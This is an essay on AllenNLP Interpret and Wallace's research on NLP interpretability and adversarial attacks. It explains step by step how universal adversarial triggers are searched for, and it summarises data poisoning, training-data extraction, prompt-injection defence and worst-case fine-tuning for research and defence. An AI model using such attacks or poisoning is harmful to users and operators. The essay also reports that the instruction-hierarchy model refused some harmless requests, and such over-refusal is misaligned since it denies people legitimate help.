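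Faithfulness was one of the tutorial's open problems. According to Wagner, most methods do not accurately capture the reasons for a prediction, and some image methods highlight prominent edges whatever the model does. A small change to the input can also alter a saliency map substantially. The tutorial advised comparing approximate methods with their slower exact versions, as Feng and colleagues did when they checked gradient-based deletions against actual ones. In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), including Wallace, showed that a developer can make a model's gradients misleading while barely changing its predictions. They advised using several methods that are as varied as possible.

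The deeper problem is that explanations have no ground truth. Researchers can compare a sentiment label with a human judgement, but they have no list of the words a network used to predict it. They can ask people to mark the words they think are important, but agreement with those marks measures only how plausible the explanation seems to people. They can also delete the highlighted words and measure how far the model's confidence falls, but this test again relies on the model's confidence on broken sentences.

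The tutorial therefore recommended testing whether explanations are useful to people. Wagner describes three such tests:

- Developers look for errors in a model, with and without explanations, and researchers count how many they find in a fixed time.
- People do a task with the model's help, and researchers compare how well they do with different kinds of information.
- People see explanations of a model's predictions and then try to imitate the model.

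Explanations had produced some impressive results in human studies, but they had also misled people or overloaded them with information. Wagner reports that showing people the model's confidence is a strong baseline. An explanation is hard to justify if it helps them no more than that number does. Even a more helpful explanation may be unfaithful to the model, because these studies measure usefulness rather than faithfulness.

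### The end of the library, and the tools that followed

AI2 no longer maintains the toolkit. AllenNLP's home page has a notice that the library is in maintenance mode, with no new features and with bug fixes only until 16 December 2022. AI2 explains on its AllenNLP Library page that it stopped development to focus on projects that better fit current research. It archived the code for the online demos, *allennlp-demo*, on 20 January 2023, with a notice that neither the library nor the demo was still maintained.

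The home page suggests replacements for most parts of AllenNLP, but for Interpret and a companion module on fairness it says "There is no alternative to it", with a call for a volunteer maintainer. As far as the methods go, that was an overstatement, because *The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) had already presented a Google tool with gradient-based maps, LIME and HotFlip. The tool worked with models from any software framework and let users move from one example to patterns across a dataset of up to about 10,000 examples. It was less closely integrated with the model, so a method such as integrated gradients needed more code than in AllenNLP Interpret. Google's tool, since renamed the Learning Interpretability Tool, now also handles images and tables.

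Researchers in 2025 and 2026 can choose among several libraries for computing word importances. In *Interpreto*, Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) compare their library of the same name with Captum, SHAP, Inseq and Ferret. Interpreto works with models from Hugging Face, the main public collection of open models, and explains generated text one output word at a time. It offers ten methods, including AllenNLP Interpret's three saliency methods but not HotFlip or input reduction. By default, it multiplies the gradient by the embedding and keeps the sign, which AllenNLP Interpret discarded.

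Poché and colleagues also test their code on small models they built by hand, for which they know the right explanation. This can catch programming errors, but it can't show that a method is faithful to a large trained model. They advise users to treat explanations as "diagnostic evidence rather than ground truth" and to confirm them with other tests.

Much of the newer software examines the network's internals instead. TransformerLens, a widely used library, gives researchers access to a model's internal values. Until recently, its developers had to rewrite each type of model inside the library, and support lagged behind new releases. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a new version in April. This version leaves the original model intact, attaches hooks to it, and supports 48 model architectures. AllenNLP Interpret also relied on hooks, but only for models inside a library that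 AI2 later abandoned.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) draws a graph that runs from the input words, through internal features, to the output. A feature is a pattern of activity that a person can often label. For a sentence beginning "The keys on the cabinet", one feature in Google's Gemma 2 model appears to respond to the ends of plural subjects. A saliency map could at most highlight "keys", whereas the graph gives a hypothesis about how "keys" affects the model's prediction of the next word. Users can test the hypothesis by changing a feature's value and checking whether the output changes as expected.

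Some of the old difficulties remain. Switching off features one at a time requires a separate run for each, just as leave-one-out does for words, and Hanna and colleagues note that the faster gradient estimates are less accurate. Their own method computes the links between features exactly, but only by holding the model's attention patterns fixed, so it often misses what determined them. The software is also still scattered. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) complain in *CircuitKIT* that researchers have to stitch together separate programs to find, evaluate and use these circuits. Wallace's group said something similar about explanation code in 2019.

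## From explaining predictions to attacking models

The saliency maps in AllenNLP Interpret all depend on the probability a model assigns to its own answer. Wallace and Feng already distrusted that probability in 2018, and Wallace and colleagues tried to replace it in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*.

### Word importance from similar training examples

They used deep k-nearest neighbours, a technique that Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel had tested on images. Each layer of a network turns a sentence into a new list of numbers. After training, the method runs every training example through the network and stores these lists with the label the model predicts for each example. For a new sentence, it finds the 75 stored examples with the closest lists at each layer. The "conformity" of a prediction is the share of these neighbours whose stored label matches it. If 60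 of the 75 neighbours at every layer are reviews labelled positive, a "positive" prediction has a conformity of 0.80.

Leave-one-out then works as before, except that a word's importance is the fall in conformity when it is removed. The neighbours can also be used to predict the label with almost no loss of accuracy. One model scored 86.7 per cent on film reviews with its ordinary prediction method and 86.6 per cent with neighbours.

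The new saliency maps highlighted fewer words. Wallace and colleagues counted a word as highlighted if its share of the sentence's total importance exceeded 0.05. In test sentences of about 20 words, conformity highlighted 3.65 words on average, compared with 5.79 for ordinary leave-one-out and 5.32 for the gradient. In the 66 sentences with "terribly", the word's average rank moved from 1.68, close to the most negative, to 7.9.

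These maps look more sensible, which makes them plausible but doesn't show that they are faithful to the network. Conformity describes the nearest-neighbour classifier, so if the network's own output layer treats "terribly" as a bad sign, a conformity map can hide the fault. Redundant inputs are already a problem for ordinary leave-one-out, and they are a bigger one here. If a review praises a film in four different ways, its map may highlight nothing.

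Wallace and colleagues also applied the method to SNLI, whose artifacts come partly from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. To contradict a premise, for example, workers often used a negation or wrote that someone was sleeping. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues had already listed the words most strongly associated with each label. The method ranked "nobody" as the most important word in every contradiction example that contained it, as did ordinary leave-one-out, which uses confidence instead of conformity. The two methods differed on most other artifacts. For example, the word "no" had an average rank of 2.53 under conformity and 5.74 under confidence.

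Wallace and colleagues took the higher ranks as a sign that conformity exposes bias better. That assumes the model relied on these words, which a ranking can't establish. A more direct test is to add such a word to other hypotheses and see whether the prediction changes.

### Explanations in the hands of question writers

A saliency map also shows an attacker which words to change. In *Trick Me If You Can* (2018), Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues showed explanations of a model's predictions to people who write questions for Quizbowl, a trivia competition for schools and universities. A Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues that get easier, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. While a writer typed, an interface showed the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words behind its answer. The writers tried to produce questions that people could still answer but that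 the model would get wrong, or at least answer later.

One writer began a question about Johannes Brahms by naming Karl Ferdinand Pohl, and the model answered correctly. After seeing that Pohl's name was on Brahms's Wikipedia page, the writer instead described him as the archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the model changed its answer to Chopin.

The 115 writers produced 1,213 questions. Experienced players answered 89.7 per cent of a sample correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent of ordinary questions, so the new questions were no harder for people. Models did much worse on them. The accuracy of a neural model that the writers never saw fell from 54.1 to 32.4 per cent on questions written to fool a search-based system. A leading Quizbowl program had beaten a team of experts 475–200 on ordinary questions, but it lost 300–30 to a comparable team on questions from the same round of writing.

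The explanations' contribution is less clear. In one case, a writer removed the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola" from a question about conic sections and added a clue about volume, and the model wrongly answered "sphere". Another writer used the highlights to make several edits but never fooled the neural model and gave up. In interviews, writers said the interface was most useful for revealing overused clues. Measuring the benefit would require a control group that wrote without the highlights.

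### From deleting a word to replacing it

For the neural model, the highlights came from the dot product of a word's embedding and its gradient, as in input reduction. The same straight-line approximation also works for attacks. If a word's embedding moves from v_i to some new value v′, the confidence changes by about

f(v′) − f(v_i) ≈ gradient · (v′ − v_i)

Deleting the word corresponds roughly to v′ = 0. The right side is then −gradient · v_i, the word's importance with the sign reversed. Replacing the word means setting v′ to another word's embedding. The table continues the invented example of "charming", with embedding (0.5, −1.0), gradient (0.8, −0.2) and a starting confidence of 0.90.

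| Edit | New embedding | Change in embedding | Estimated change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "charming" | (0, 0) | (−0.5, 1.0) | −0.60 |
| Replace with "pleasant" | (0.4, −0.7) | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.14 |
| Replace with "dull" | (−0.6, 0.5) | (−1.1, 1.5) | −1.18 |

The last estimate is impossible, because a confidence of 0.90 can't fall by more than 0.90. It still identifies "dull" as the most damaging replacement. An attacker can use the estimates to shortlist replacements and then run the model on the best candidates, so errors in the size of the estimates matter little. These errors matter more in a saliency map, which displays the estimates themselves.

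### One trigger for every input

HotFlip uses this formula to edit one sentence at a time. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used it to find a universal adversarial trigger, a short string of tokens (words or parts of words) that pushes a model towards one chosen prediction when added to any input. The search looks for the trigger t_adv that minimises

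E [ L(ỹ, f(t_adv; t)) ]

Here t is an input from the dataset, f(t_adv; t) is the model's output when the trigger is added before that input, and ỹ is the label the attacker wants. The loss L is low when the model gives ỹ a high probability, and E is the average over all inputs. Because the loss is averaged, the search favours a trigger that works on many inputs over one that works perfectly on a few.

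For SNLI, the trigger was a single word in front of the hypothesis. The search for a word that turns "entailment" into "contradiction" goes as follows:

1. Put the word "the" in front of each hypothesis in a batch of entailment examples.
2. Compute the loss for "contradiction" and average its gradient at the added word over the batch.
3. Use the replacement formula to estimate how much every word in the vocabulary would lower the loss, and keep the best 40.
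4. Run the model with these candidates, keep the one with the lowest loss, and repeat with a new batch.

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers using the combined gradients of two classifiers, and kept a third out of the search to test whether the triggers would also work on it. The table shows percentage accuracy on test examples for one of the two classifiers used in the search and for the third.

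| Correct label | Word added | Attacked model, before and after | Third model, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | nobody | 89.46 → 0.15 | 90.88 → 0.50 |
| Neutral | nobody | 79.71 → 8.45 | 83.04 → 13.61 |
| Contradiction | joyously | 84.80 → 70.93 | 85.17 → 60.67 |

The attacked model labelled 99.43 per cent of the entailment examples as contradictions when "nobody" was added in front. The triggers also worked well on other models, although the third model differed from the one in the table mainly in its embeddings.

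One objection is that adding "nobody" may change the correct answer. A reader could take "nobody a man is wearing a blue shirt" as a clumsy denial, which would make "contradiction" a reasonable answer. The sentiment experiment is less open to this objection because the researchers barred words that express sentiment. Putting "zoning tapping fiennes" in front of positive film reviews still cut a model's accuracy on them from 86.2 to 29.1 per cent. The researchers also found a trigger that made the language model GPT-2 produce offensive text after a wide range of inputs.

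### What the triggers explain

In a comment on the forum LessWrong, Wallace described the paper as finding the "optimal worst-case prompt" and then using it to analyse models. "Optimal" overstates the result, since the search is approximate, but using the prompt to analyse models makes the attack a form of explanation.

For SNLI, Wallace and colleagues scored how strongly each hypothesis word goes with each label, using pointwise mutual information:

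log [ p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label)) ]

The score is above zero when a word and a label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Nobody" had the highest score for contradiction, and most of the other successful triggers also ranked near the top for their target label. The researchers then skipped the gradient search and took high-scoring words straight from the data. Adding "no" to entailment examples cut the attacked model's accuracy to 2.26 per cent, and adding "tv" cut it to 1.45 per cent. Because "tv" doesn't negate a sentence, changed meaning can't explain the whole effect.

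This is stronger evidence than the 2018 word rankings, which showed that "nobody" mattered in sentences that already contained it. But the triggers changed the prediction for nearly every entailment example. The toolkit's "in downtown" example had no such check across a dataset.

The same explanation worked less well for SQuAD. There the attacker put the trigger before the paragraph and included the desired answer in it, such as "new york" for questions beginning with "where". One trigger made a model give exactly that answer to 46.7 per cent of such questions, compared with 16.9 per cent for "new york" alone. Wallace and colleagues measured which words tend to occur within four places of a correct answer. "Because", which was in the "why" trigger, had the strongest association with answers to "why" questions. Yet other trigger words never occurred that close to an answer in the data.

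They also built triggers by picking randomly from the ten most strongly associated words. The best of 20 attempts succeeded on only 19.9 per cent of "where" questions, slightly more than "new york" alone. Word order also mattered, which a list of associated words cannot explain. Shuffling the words of the "why" trigger cut its success rate from 31.6 to 1.7 per cent on average.

The triggers also work partly because the models select answers of the right type. When Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, the triggers succeeded every time for "who", "when" and "where", and 96 per cent of the time for "why". This is weaker evidence of a fault than it looks, because if the whole question is "where?", "new york" is as good an answer as any other place in the paragraph. The 46.7 per cent success rate on full questions is stronger evidence, because the rest of the question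 should have ruled out "new york".

### Artifacts that partial-input tests miss

Researchers had found many of SNLI's artifacts with a partial-input test, which trains a new model on only part of each example, such as the hypothesis. If that model does much better than guessing, the hypotheses must contain clues to some of the labels. Some researchers also concluded that a dataset is free of artifacts if the model doesn't beat guessing by much. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) showed why this doesn't follow.

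They designed a version of SNLI with one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Together, the two code words give the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

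Every code word occurs with all three labels, so one code word alone gives no information about the label. A model that sees the code words in both sentences can label every example correctly without understanding either sentence.

Feng and colleagues then looked for such patterns in the real SNLI. A BERT model scored 88.28 per cent on full examples and 70.10 per cent on hypotheses alone. Adding just the last noun of the premise to the hypothesis raised the score to 74.6 per cent. This 4.5-point gain amounts to 15 per cent of the supposedly hard examples, the 29.9 per cent that the hypothesis-only model had missed.

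In one of these, the noun was "camera" and the hypothesis was "The young boy is crying." The model now correctly predicted "contradiction", apparently because children near cameras in the training data tend to be smiling. Feng and colleagues count this as an artifact because a person who saw only "camera" would not call the hypothesis a contradiction, though one could also call it weak but real knowledge about photographs.

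The warning also applies to triggers. A fixed word can't adapt to each premise, so it will miss patterns that depend on both sentences. Wallace and colleagues suspected that triggers rarely pushed SNLI models towards "entailment" because models associate that label with word overlap, which no single trigger can increase for every pair.

### The later turn to security

Wallace later warned in *Security and Privacy in NLP*, a set of lecture slides for a Stanford course, that user interfaces, interactivity and explainability "all provide new attack surfaces and insights for adversaries". He added that explanations make it easier to steal a commercial model by training a copy on its outputs. The slides include no experiment showing this, but the Quizbowl writers used explanations to defeat a model.

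Two later papers cite the trigger work directly. In one, *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), Wallace, Zhao and colleagues planted examples in a sentiment model's training data to make it call negative sentences about a James Bond film positive. The planted examples never mentioned the film. To write them, the researchers used the trigger paper's method of scoring replacement words by a dot product with a gradient. With 50 planted examples among about 67,000, the attack worked on 49 per cent of test sentences, and ordinary accuracy fell by no more than 0.1 percentage points.

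The other is a defence. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to put a developer's instructions above a user's, and a user's above any text from websites or tools. This protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The paper cites the trigger work as a precedent for generating attacks automatically, but its own attacks came from a language model trained by reinforcement learning rather than from input gradients. The training data contained no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, but the model's resistance to them still rose by over 30 per cent. The model also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this the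 first training-based response to prompt injection, but Wallace's group cites a slightly earlier one by Sizhe Chen and colleagues.

The connection between the early work and two other papers is an inference from their methods. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues, 2020) recovered over 600 passages of GPT-2's training data word for word. The researchers generated a large amount of text with GPT-2 and picked out passages to which it gave unusually high probability, for example in comparison with a smaller model. Like the early work, this method treats a model's probabilities as clues to what the model has learned, but it uses no input gradients.

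Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss for anyone to download, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. They reported the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026). The fine-tuned model still performed worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level, and this contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. The study looked for the worst model an attacker could make from the released weights, rather than the worst input to a fixed model, as the trigger search had done.
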